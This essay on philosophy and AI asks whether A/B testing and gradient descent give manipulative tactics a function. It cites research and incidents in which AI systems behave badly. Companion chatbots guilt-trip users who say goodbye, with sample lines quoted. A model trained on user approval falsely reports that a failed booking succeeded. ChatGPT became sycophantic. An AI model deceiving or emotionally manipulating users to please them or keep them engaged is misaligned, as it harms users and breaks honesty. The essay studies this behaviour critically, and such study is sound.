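# A/B Testing and Gradient Descent Compared as Sources of Manipulative Function

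## How a tactic can survive because it works

A/B testing and gradient descent are two ways of improving something by measuring how well it does. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page or message to randomly assigned groups of users and compares a chosen measure, such as sales. Developers use gradient descent to train most modern AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots. It repeatedly shifts all of a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, slightly in the direction that most lowers a measured error or raises a measured reward. Both procedures favour whatever scores well, even if nobody knows why it does. So a company can end up with a manipulative sales tactic, or a language model with a manipulative way of talking, that nobody planned. How alike these two outcomes are is partly a question about engineering and partly one for the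 philosophy of biology, which has long dealt with things that exist because of what they do.

A tactic is a repeatable way of influencing someone, and the same tactic can appear in both settings. Take a subscription service that wants fewer customers to cancel. Its cancellation page plainly states the date the subscription will end and has a button to confirm. A marketer drafts a second version that dwells on how much the staff have relied on the customer's support and labels the button "I don't mind letting the team down". The company shows each version to half of the customers who try to cancel. Fewer cancel after seeing the second version, so the company keeps it.

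Nobody writes the replies of a chatbot sold as a companion. Its developer trains it on users' approval, or on whether they keep chatting. With enough training, the chatbot may come to answer "I have to go now" with something like "Already? I suppose I'll just sit here alone, then." This happens when replies of that sort keep people talking, so they score better and training makes them more likely.

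Both halves of the example have counterparts in real products. Designers use Harry Brignull's term "confirmshaming" for wording that shames users out of a choice, and *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, gives an example from radioshack.com. *Facebook* (Gray and colleagues, 2017), an entry in a public catalogue of deceptive designs, records that Facebook's account-deactivation page showed departing users friends who "would miss them" and displayed a counter-argument to whatever reason they gave for leaving. Some companies simply make it hard to leave. For *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), Sheil, Acar and colleagues posed as German, Dutch, English, Texan and Californian customers, subscribed to news sites and then tried to cancel. Several sites made them telephone a representative or type a set phrase.

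De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The second most common was to imply that the companion would suffer, as in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers built around wellness, used none in its replies.

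The same researchers then tried these lines on 1,161 people, each of whom chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After the plea just quoted, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93. The largest effect came from a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages.

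The audit shows that the tactic works, but not how it got into the apps. An employee may have written it into the companion's instructions, the underlying model may have learned it from romantic fiction, or training on engagement may have favoured it. The tactic's effectiveness explains its presence only if training favoured it or the employee left it in after seeing it keep users from leaving. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how each procedure operates.

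### How an A/B test works

A person or an AI agent first writes the variants, the versions that the test will compare. The existing version is usually the control and the new one the treatment. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent drafts new prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. One to three drafts that pass clinical review then run against the current prompt for about 48 hours, and the test measures how many users come back the next day.

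Software then assigns each user to a variant at random and keeps the user on that variant at every visit. The groups should therefore differ systematically only in the variant they see, and any difference in outcome larger than chance would produce is caused by the variant. Comparisons without random assignment can mislead badly. Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users both run into more errors and have more reason to stay.

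The analyst then averages the chosen measure over the users who saw each variant. The treatment effect is the mean under B minus the mean under A. Suppose 20,000 customers reach the cancellation page, 10,000 for each message, and 8% of those who see the plain message change their minds, compared with 11% of those who see the guilt-inducing one. The effect is three percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 points, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap.

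Last, the company decides whether to ship the new version to everyone or drop it. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) say in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that this decision should rest on one agreed measure that moves within a couple of weeks and still predicts what the company wants in the long run. Such a measure can be hard to find. A search engine that gives worse results gets more queries, because people have to search again, so a team that counted queries over a fortnight would mistake a worse product for a better one. The guilt-inducing message may present the same problem, since in a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells also raised people's stated intention to abandon the app. Two services testing the same pair of messages could therefore keep different ones if one service counts cancellations averted this week and the other counts subscribers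 a year from now.

Foresight plays a smaller part in which variants survive A/B testing than one might expect. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, Kohavi and colleagues report. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi and Longbotham. The people who proposed the failed ideas were presumably confident too, so confidence explains rather little of why a variant survives.

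Kohavi (2016) notes in a talk that a controlled experiment shows which variant won but not why. In the goodbye study, the researchers asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt. Guilt did not account for the extra engagement under any of the messages, including those that look designed to produce it. Anger accounted for some of it, as did curiosity when the companion hinted at something untold, and many people apparently replied out of politeness. Guilt may well require knowing the companion for longer than fifteen minutes. Still, a marketer who believes she has tested guilt may have tested anger or politeness, and she could not tell the difference from the sales figures.

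### How gradient descent works

A language model contains billions of parameters. Together they fix its policy, the rule that gives, for any text so far, a probability for each possible continuation. Training needs a measure of error, a single number that depends on the parameters and that is lower when the model does better. The gradient of the error is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The update rule is then

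new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

Gradient descent changes each parameter in the direction that would reduce the error, with larger changes to parameters that affect the error more. Developers choose a small number as the step size. After each step, the program measures the error on fresh examples, computes a new gradient and takes another step.

The result of gradient descent depends on the error being reduced. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 20% and about 0.7 for 50%. Users play no part in this stage, but the model can still learn manipulative language because the text includes novels and other writing in which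 people manipulate one another. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) calls this imitation the simplest route by which manipulation could arise in a language model, and notes that such passages are difficult to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. A pretrained model may therefore be able to produce the wounded goodbye before any customer has used it.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on rewards, which are numbers that training is meant to raise, such as a rater's approval score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses to prompts, which are rated using reward signals, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In April 2025,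 one update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thinks the new signal probably contributed.

In a toy version of the goodbye, a single parameter governs how the chatbot answers a farewell. It starts by giving a guilt-inducing reply with probability 0.1 and a plain one with probability 0.9. Users send another message 60% of the time after the first and 40% of the time after the second, and each further message earns a reward of 1. If the parameter sets the probability *p* through an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope of the average reward is *p* × (1 − *p*) × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.018. If the error is minus the reward and the step size is 1, the update rule raises the parameter by 0.018, and the probability of the guilt-inducing reply rises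 from 10% to a little under 10.2%. Each later step starts from the new value, and the chatbot gives the guilt-inducing reply half the time after about 67 steps and nine times in ten after about 133. Real training, by contrast, has to estimate the slope from a sample of replies, and every parameter affects much more than farewells.

There is a further complication in practice. Whether a user stays is an event in the world, and no formula connects it to the model's parameters, so developers cannot compute its gradient directly. They often train a second model to predict the reward and use its predictions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to give each reply a score *r* by minimising

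error = −log σ(*r* of the chosen reply − *r* of the rejected reply),

where σ is the logistic curve again, so that the error shrinks as the chosen reply's score pulls ahead. These scores supplied the main reward. Other models predicted users' behaviour, including whether a user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used that prediction, with the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, to help select which of the model's own replies it should learn to imitate. A reply that talks someone out of leaving would tend to do well on such a measure, by whatever means it worked.

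Meta then tested each new model on real users in a seven-day A/B test, and seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch had higher engagement than the previous one. The two procedures are thus often stages of one process, in which gradient descent produces a candidate model and an A/B test helps the company decide whether to release it.

Experiments confirm that this kind of training can give a model a manipulative tactic it did not have before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training had left it mostly well behaved, and trained it on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users disliked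 hearing about errors. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was claiming that the booking had gone through or casting doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the result shows what training on such feedback can do but is little evidence of how often real people give it.

### Proper function and manipulation

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to anyone with a stethoscope, but nobody thinks that hearts are *for* thumping. Pumping is different because it helps explain why animals have hearts. Philosophers use the term "proper function" for the effect that explains, through a thing's history, why the thing is there. A thing can have a proper function and still fail to perform it.

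An effect cannot bring about its own cause, but the effects of earlier instances of a trait can help explain why later ones exist. Garson, a philosopher of biology, illustrates this standard explanation with zebra stripes. According to the leading theory, biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. Striped zebras in the past suffered less from flies and left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is part of the reason there are striped zebras now. Philosophers disagree about what kind of history this kind of explanation requires, but natural selection is the model case.

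This kind of account distinguishes functions, by-products and malfunctions, which a list of effects would not. Pumping is the heart's function. The noise is a by-product because it came with the pumping but does not explain why selection favoured hearts that pump. Cardiac arrest counts as a malfunction because a stopped heart still has the history that gave it the function of pumping. The account also does not refer to anyone's purposes. Nobody intended the zebra's stripes, and their function does not depend on whether biologists know about flies.

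The cancellation message seems to fit. The company keeps showing it because it held customers back during the test, so holding customers back looks like its function. Any angry letters the longer text also brings in are a by-product. When a customer reads the message, laughs and cancels, it has failed at its function, much as the pleading companion did in the study by De Freitas and colleagues when a participant told it, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". By-products can be hard to identify in a real case. For example, the longer message may also have made the page slow to load, so that a few customers gave up waiting for the button. Whether the delay is a by-product or part of how the message works depends on what made the difference in the test, which measured only the total effect.

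Many tactics that survive because they work are not manipulative. A page that reminds customers of a month already paid for may save as many subscriptions as the guilt-inducing one, by giving them something true and relevant to consider. A tactic is *manipulative by function* when it influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning and is present partly because it does so. The second half of this definition follows a proposal in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short essay by philosophers who want an account of manipulation that does not rely on intentions.

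The definition does not depend on intent. The marketer may have meant to shame customers, or may have written what she thought was a warm thank-you that happened to shame them. If the message was kept because shame clouded customers' judgement, the definition classifies it the same way in both cases. The definition can also distinguish between two chatbots that say identical things. Suppose one learned its plaintive goodbyes from novels and no later training favoured them, while the other acquired them because they kept users from leaving. Users would notice no difference, but only the second chatbot's goodbyes are candidates for being manipulative by function.

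It is harder to say whether gradient descent gives a tactic the same sort of history as an A/B test does, because the two procedures differ in several ways. One is the unit of selection, meaning the thing that is kept or dropped. For the service this is a single message, while for the chatbot it is perhaps a sampled reply, or perhaps a whole set of parameters that also governs how it tells jokes. Another is the population of rivals. The service compares two finished messages, and it is not obvious what in training corresponds to the one that lost. The A/B test also searches only a handful of drafts, whereas training can search any reply the model might produce. The test may be a single trial lasting two weeks, while training may involve many thousands of small updates. A tactic learned in training might also carry over to new situations. The guilt-inducing message stays on the cancellation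 page, but a chatbot might try the same tone on a user who only wants to change the subject. Finally, a manager can read the winning message before it ships, while the people who approve a new model can only sample what it might say.

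## The case that both processes produce manipulative functions

Despite these differences, a simple argument supports treating the cancellation message and the chatbot's goodbye alike. Each is there partly because it keeps people from leaving. If it does this by clouding their judgement, it is there partly because it clouds their judgement. The argument needs an account of manipulation based on why an influence is present rather than on what anybody intended, and an account of function broad enough to cover both a web page and a neural network. Philosophers have defended accounts of both kinds, largely in separate debates.

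### Manipulation without intentions

Most philosophers who write about manipulation think that a manipulator must intend, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, while showing too little concern for that person as an agent. Algorithms do not seem to intend anything. Their engineers could be the real manipulators, but Cardiff University's essay describes a hypothetical case in which the engineer has no such intention either. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, expecting it to find things they are already interested in. The algorithm measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After training, it shows Americans of every political leaning far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos and others find them repulsive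 but engrossing, and both groups watch and click a lot.

Dropping intention and defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning would count too many things as manipulation, according to Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, whose *Manipulative Machines* (2022) the essay summarises. Someone who mistakes mud for a crack forms a false belief, but the mud has not manipulated them. In another of their cases, Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship that revolved around heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his ex-partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants without any reasoning on his part, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

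The four philosophers therefore add a condition. Influence counts as manipulation only if the behaviour occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud fails this condition because its tendency to mislead people had no part in where it landed. The stranger fails it too, since the stranger would look the same if Daniel had stayed at home. Advertising can meet the condition, since a perfume advertisement that plays on readers' insecurity may be in the magazine partly because that sells perfume. The Instagram algorithm also meets it, because it shows the propaganda partly because doing so gets people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. On this view, the algorithm itself is the manipulator. The philosophers conclude that companies should take precautions before releasing such systems, whatever their engineers intend.

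This condition is necessary for manipulation but may not be sufficient. A fire alarm is loud partly because loud noises get people moving before they think, yet few would call it manipulative, perhaps because it also conveys something true and urgent. *Manipulative Machines* does not present the condition as a theory of proper function, and it leaves open the choice between this approach and its rivals, though it expresses optimism about this one. Calling a tactic manipulative *by function* therefore goes a step further than the four philosophers do.

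A tactic can meet their condition through past selection, as the cancellation message does if it stays on the page because it kept earlier customers from cancelling. It can also meet the condition through prediction. Suppose the subscription service installs software that uses each customer's history to estimate how likely they are to stay after seeing different messages. For one customer, it estimates a 10% chance with the plain message, 20% with a joke and 35% with the guilt-inducing message, so it shows her the last one. That message appears because of its expected effect, even if no customer has seen it before. People who know their relatives well can manipulate them in much the same way, without many earlier attempts.

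Only the argument from selection depends on the comparison with A/B tests. If a chatbot predicts that a lonely user will respond to guilt and produces a guilt-inducing reply for that reason, the reply could be manipulative even if gradient descent were nothing like an A/B test. Many real systems combine selection and prediction. A recommendation algorithm, for example, typically learns from past clicks and uses what it learned to predict the next one.

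### Functions without offspring

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a thing can have a function without reproducing, which would allow cancellation messages and chatbot habits to have functions. According to the traditional "selected effects" theory, a trait's function is whatever it does that led natural selection, or a similar process, to favour it. Garson widens the theory to cover differential retention, in which one thing lasts longer than its rivals because of what it does, without producing copies. A function of a trait is then any activity that helped it either to reproduce more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them.

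Garson's main examples come from the nervous system. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one is still connected, because the connections (synapses) compete and the winner drives out the rest. Synapses do not reproduce, but the survivor outlasts its rivals because of something it does, and Garson holds that doing this becomes its function.

He defends the wider theory with an argument from parity. He thinks the best reason to accept the traditional theory is that it accounts for three features of functions: they differ from lucky accidents, they help to explain why a trait exists, and a trait can fail to perform them. Differential retention accounts for these features equally well. The synapse is there because it carried signals, and it may one day fail to carry them. Anyone who accepts the traditional theory for this reason should therefore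 accept the wider one, which drops a restriction that isn't needed to explain the three features.

The argument will not persuade anyone who rejects selected effects altogether. Garson claims that competition between synapses creates functions because it accounts for the same three features as natural selection does, not because the two processes closely resemble each other. For those who accept selected effects, a difference between A/B testing and gradient descent, however large in engineering terms, therefore counts against treating them alike only if it affects one of those features. Critics reply that on this theory too many things have functions, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones and nobody thinks that their hardness has a function. Some conclude that functions require copying.

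Garson also discusses learning by trial and error, which is closer to what happens to a chatbot. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever. Pulling the lever brings a food pellet, so the animal comes to pull it more often than it runs or jumps. It is correct to say that the animal behaves this way because the behaviour brings food. Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's main developers, regards each pull as a copy of earlier pulls. Garson suspects it is more accurate to say that one disposition has outlasted the others, but on his theory the behaviour gains a function either way.

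In a later paper, Garson gives an example of a behaviour that works by influencing another person. An infant learns that a piercing cry is more likely to attract its father than a gentler one, so it uses the piercing cry more often. The cry thereby gains the function of attracting the father, whether or not the infant intends anything. This function alone does not make the cry manipulative, since a father who hears a piercing cry usually has good reason to come.

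Both halves of the running example seem to fit. The cancellation page has room for only one message, much as the rat's muscle fibre ends up with only one nerve, and the guilt-inducing message outlasted the plain one because it kept more customers. The chatbot is more like the animal with the lever, with rewards in place of food. In both cases, the tactic is there partly because it keeps people from leaving.

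However, strengthening a tactic is not enough to give it a function. When one brain cell often activates another, the connection between them tends to grow stronger, a pattern known as Hebb's rule. Garson denies that this creates new functions by itself, because one connection can grow stronger without another growing weaker. The toy version of the goodbye does involve a kind of competition. The probabilities of the two replies must add up to one, so the guilt-inducing reply can become more likely only if the plain one becomes less likely. In a full language model, a single update changes how the chatbot answers everything, so it is less clear what competes with what.

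Applying the theory to web pages and chatbots also extends it, because Garson offers it as an account of living things, not artefacts. Artefacts arguably get their functions from the people who make them. If the marketer wrote the message as a warm thank-you, she gave it the function of thanking customers, whereas the A/B test gave it the function of holding them back. Garson accepts that different processes can give one thing conflicting functions. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then acquired through learning the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. If artefacts work the same way, the message can have the function the test selected even though the marketer meant it kindly.

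Another objection is that neither process selects for clouded judgement, because the test counts cancellations and training adds up rewards. But natural selection depends on numbers of offspring, and the zebra's stripes still have the more specific function of keeping flies off, because that is how they led to more offspring. Similarly, if the message prevented cancellations by shaming people out of thinking clearly, clouding their judgement is part of the reason it survived. The message was not manipulative if it worked by reminding them of staff whose work they valued.

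### Which stages of training qualify

Developers use gradient descent at every stage of training, but not every stage can give a tactic this kind of function. An idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea helps to separate the stages. Williams (2025) borrows it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, which addresses the different question of whether language models can represent the world. On this view, a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped to establish it, whether through evolution, an individual's survival or learning from feedback. Frogs' habit of snapping at small black things in the air persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

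In pretraining, the updates depend only on which word came next in the text, so a false continuation does as well as a true one if it is equally likely. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people, not having heard, go on writing "Warsaw". A model with only pretraining still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because it has predicted the text correctly, but a model whose task is to name the actual capital has failed. Similarly, if a pretrained model has learned from novels to write goodbyes in which a character sounds hurt, it succeeds when such a goodbye is what would come next in the story, even if the reader stops reading at once. A chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations fails if the reader leaves at that point.

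Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a similar argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They are more confident that language models undergo something like learning than that they undergo the right kind of selection, but they note that, on some prominent theories, learning is enough to produce functions. They also distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word or piece of a word, from the ultimate functions this may serve. One source of ultimate functions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects how people rank answers by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Through this training, a model can acquire the function of stating facts correctly, so that a false answer counts as a failure even if it is a likely piece of text.

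Neither paper is about manipulation, so extending their arguments to it is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. If feedback on truthfulness can give a model's answers the function of being true, then feedback that depends on moving people should be able to give its replies the function of moving them. Raters knowingly apply truthfulness as a standard, but they can reward replies that cloud their judgement without any developer asking them to. A flattering reply may cloud the rater's judgement, and the rater then sincerely gives it a higher score. This is compatible with a selected effects theory, which requires only that the effect helped the reply to score well.

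Whether training on rewards can produce a manipulative function depends largely on whose reaction the reward reflects. When flattered users clicked thumbs-up on ChatGPT's replies, the rewards came from the people the replies had influenced. Meta's annotators were judging replies, not deciding whether to leave, so a pleading reply that won their votes did so by seeming engaging, which is not quite the same as keeping a user from leaving. Meta's predictions of whether users would continue a conversation come closer to rewarding the effect itself. A program that checks a model's arithmetic can supply rewards that depend on nobody's feelings, so training on rewards does not always make a manipulative function possible.

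Training a model to imitate text can also produce a manipulative function. Meta trained its model to imitate replies that were chosen partly by predicting their effect on someone. Like pretraining, this made the given text more likely, but the text was in the training data partly because of that predicted effect. Whether a stage of training can produce a manipulative function depends less on the form of the update than on why those examples or rewards were used.

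Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that pretraining is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if feedback training, a relatively marginal later step, decided whether they could represent anything. This may be a good objection to the argument about representation. It is weaker against the argument about manipulation, which concerns why a chatbot sounds wounded when users say goodbye, rather than where it got the ability to do so. In the toy version, the chatbot could give the guilt-inducing reply from the start, but training made that reply the usual one.

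A more troublesome suggestion is that pretraining can pass on functions that already exist in human language. According to Millikan, words and phrases stay in use partly because of what they do for speakers and hearers. Grindrod argues that a model trained on a vast record of that use becomes sensitive to the functions that kept those words and phrases in use. Pretraining might pass on the functions of manipulative phrases in the same way. A model's training text may well include sales emails that companies kept because they worked, in some cases after an A/B test. A model that imitates such an email produces lines that are common partly because they once bypassed someone's reasoning.

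There are two reasons to doubt that a guilt trip learned in pretraining is manipulative by function in the model, even if such lines became common in the training text because they worked on readers. First, on Millikan's account, a convention of language lasts because speaker and hearer both benefit from it, and the target of a guilt trip may not benefit. More importantly, pretraining would have taught the model the same lines if they had been equally common for some other reason, such as a fashion for melodrama. Their success with readers therefore explains their presence in the model only indirectly, whereas training on users' reactions reinforces a tactic directly because it works on users. Feedback training is thus the clearer source of manipulative functions, though the model may learn many of the tactics in pretraining.

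A model may also acquire a function without any change to its parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a few worked examples in a prompt can give a model a new task, with its own standard of success, while the prompt is in use. A company with a companion app could write a prompt that lists farewells that had kept earlier users talking and requests more like them. If the company then ran an A/B test on that prompt and kept it because fewer users left, the test would explain why the chatbot kept using plaintive goodbyes, even though gradient descent had made the model able to write them.

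## The case that training history does not settle function

The argument for treating the cancellation message and the chatbot's goodbye alike is that each tactic has its function because earlier uses of it kept people from leaving. Some philosophers accept that history creates functions but require a history of copying, and it is not obvious that training copies anything. Others doubt that history determines the function of things people make. A corkscrew seems to be for opening bottles because somebody made it for that, whatever earlier corkscrews did. Those who think manipulation requires an intention can accept this argument about functions and still deny that a chatbot manipulates anyone.

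### Functions and copying

In Ruth Millikan's theory, only copies and things that derive from them in the right way can have functions. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) defends this requirement against Garson's wider theory, which drops it.

Millikan defines B as a copy of A in some respect if B resembles A in that respect because of how A was, so that if A had been different, B would have been different in a corresponding way. A photocopy is a copy of the original in the marks on the page, but usually not in the thickness of the paper. A child's left arm is not a copy of its parents' left arms, because the child would still have been born with one if both parents had lost theirs in childhood. Genes are copies, and hearts qualify indirectly, because copied genes produce them and producing hearts that pump blood is what those genes are for.

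Without some such requirement, the theory would give functions to the stages of the water cycle, since each stage helps bring about the next. Copying alone is not enough. The earth's position and speed last year determined its position and speed this year, and if last year's had been different, this year's would have been too, so the orbit copies itself by Millikan's test. She therefore also requires selection. A thing has the function of doing F if it meets three conditions. First, some of its ancestors did F. Second, those ancestors belonged to a group in which some members lacked a certain copied feature, and having the feature correlated with doing F, partly because the feature causes F. Third, this correlation helps explain why the thing exists. For example, hearts with a certain structure pumped blood more often than hearts without it, so the genes for that structure spread.

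An example from the philosopher Justine Kingsbury suggests a problem with the view that outlasting rivals is enough to give something a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but a hard rock that finally crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas scattered rocks erode independently. Karen Neander then suggested piling the rocks up, so that the waves grind them together and the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that each rock in a pile of ten touches only its neighbours, while each member of a real population affects many of the others. But Roloff points out that in a pile of three, every rock can touch every other.

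Garson has since amended his theory to require that members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's ability to use a common resource. Two mice racing for one food pellet meet this requirement, but a hard rock grinding down a soft one does not, because it uses up nothing that the soft rock needed. Garson also argues that a copying requirement would not have excluded every unwanted case. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection when they split and grow. Another philosopher imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings happen to fall in more often, so they come to outnumber the rough ones. Their smoothness spreads through copying, yet it seems to have no function.

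This weakens the rock example as an argument for copying, but Roloff has others, including one about where a population ends. Suppose an octopus has a nerve cell that responds to crabs, with one connection that triggers an attack and another that triggers a retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain suppresses the attack connection. On Garson's theory, the surviving connection has the function of causing retreat. The two connections are obviously the relevant rivals. But the octopus also competes with other octopuses, and if it starves, its connections die with it, so the connections in the other octopuses' brains seem to belong to the population too. Garson's amendment may not exclude them, since they are of the same type and depend on the same food.

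Roloff also argues that copying and persistence explain different things. Copying can explain how a feature spread and why an individual has that feature instead of another. Persistence explains only why a particular individual is still around. Nothing multiplies under persistence, so the survivors become a larger share only as others disappear. A persisting individual also keeps nearly all its properties together, so the whole individual survives and not any one trait. Roloff concludes that functions gained by persistence, if they exist, are at best borderline cases, though he grants that they may still explain enough to be worth having.

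The A/B-tested message appears to meet Millikan's standard. The subscription service stores one text and sends it to each customer who tries to cancel. If the marketer had written "editors" instead of "staff", every customer would have read "editors", so each displayed message is a copy. During the test, more customers changed their minds after the guilt-inducing version than after the plain one, which explains why the company expanded its use from half of departing customers to all of them. Roloff says persistence cannot explain this kind of change. The messages sent during the test are more like siblings of the later ones than ancestors, because all of them come from the same stored text. This probably doesn't matter, since Millikan puts copies of a single original in one family and does not require hearts to be copies of earlier hearts.

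A chatbot in training is harder to fit into this picture. It has one set of parameters, which gradient descent adjusts in place. If that set is a single individual that persists through its adjustments, nothing has copied its plaintive way of saying goodbye. On this reading, the cancellation message has the function of shaming customers into staying, but the chatbot's habit has no such function, even though both are there because they kept people from leaving. Kingsbury (2008) argues more generally, in *Learning and selection*, that many learning processes are not selection processes, and that philosophers cannot attribute proper functions to beliefs just because people learned them. If she is right, calling gradient descent a kind of learning does not show that it creates functions.

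Yet by Millikan's own test, an adjusted parameter has a good claim to be a copy of its earlier self. If the single parameter in the toy version of the goodbye had started 0.1 higher, it would have been about 0.1 higher after the first update, so its new value resembles the old one because of what the old one was. The earth's orbit passes the test for the same reason. But the orbit has no competing variant that did worse, and the parameter may not have one either. If so, the problem with training is mainly too little selection rather than a lack of copying.

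The chatbot's replies might also count as copies, since Millikan treats an animal's lever pulls as copies of earlier pulls. The comparison works best where developers train a model to imitate replies that did well, as Meta did with its chatbot characters. If those replies had said "don't go yet" instead of "I'll be lonely", the model would have learned to say "don't go yet". Where training only rewards what the model already says, the connection between earlier and later replies is weaker, at least at first. One step of the toy training barely changes the probability of the guilt-inducing reply, so the next such reply depends far more on the parameter's starting value than on the rewards. By the time the chatbot gives that reply nine times in ten, most of the probability is due to the rewards.

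Copying also happens after training, when a company releases a model and puts copies of its parameters on many computers. If the company chose that model over the previous one because users stayed longer in an A/B test, the released copies have much the same history as the cancellation message. But the company chose a whole model, with its jokes and recipes as well as its goodbyes. Roloff's point about whole individuals applies here, but it also applies to the message, whose new text and button label were chosen together. The company could at least test the button by itself.

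The copying requirement gives some reason to be more confident that the A/B-tested message has a function than that the chatbot's habit does. But it is a weak basis for denying that the habit has one. That denial depends on describing training as one thing that persists through changes, and Millikan's test would also allow describing it as a series of copies.

### The purposes of makers and users

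According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly define artefacts as objects made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. The definition goes back to Aristotle's distinction between things that exist by nature and things that exist by craft. Web pages and chatbots exist by craft, so a theory of function built for biological traits such as stripes and synapses may not suit them. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists a history of selection and use as only one possible source of an artefact's function. The function may instead depend on what the designers intended or on what users do with the artefact. A component may also get its function from its role in a larger system, as a spam filter does in a system for managing email.

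Functions are hard to derive from designers' intentions in neural networks, because engineers do not write the parts that matter. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, discusses Hurshman's account of this problem in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). To intend a component to do something, an engineer needs some belief about how it works. Engineers have no such beliefs about the components of an opaque network, so Hurshman argues that these lack functions derived from intentions. By the same reasoning, if nobody at the companion company knew that its chatbot said goodbye plaintively, nobody there can have intended the plaintive goodbyes to keep users from leaving.

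The abstract's reply is that people's intentions can give a component a function indirectly. An AI system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. Anything a component does that contributes to this function is then a function of the component, even if nobody knows the component exists. The main example is Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but according to the abstract, forming them was the minerals' function because the plates helped the concrete last as the Romans wanted.

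The abstract is about what gives a network's internal states their meaning and does not discuss manipulation, but the definition extends easily to tactics. Suppose the subscription service runs its cancellation page to keep subscribers, and the guilt-inducing message helps by shaming people. Shaming people is then a deployment function of the message, even if the marketer thought she had written a warm thank-you. Similarly, suppose the companion company deploys its chatbot to keep users talking, and the plaintive goodbyes help by making users feel responsible for it. Making users feel responsible is then a deployment function of the goodbyes, whether the chatbot picked them up from novels, rewards or an employee's instructions. The distinction between pretraining and feedback training, which matters a great deal on a historical account, does not affect whether a tactic has a deployment function.

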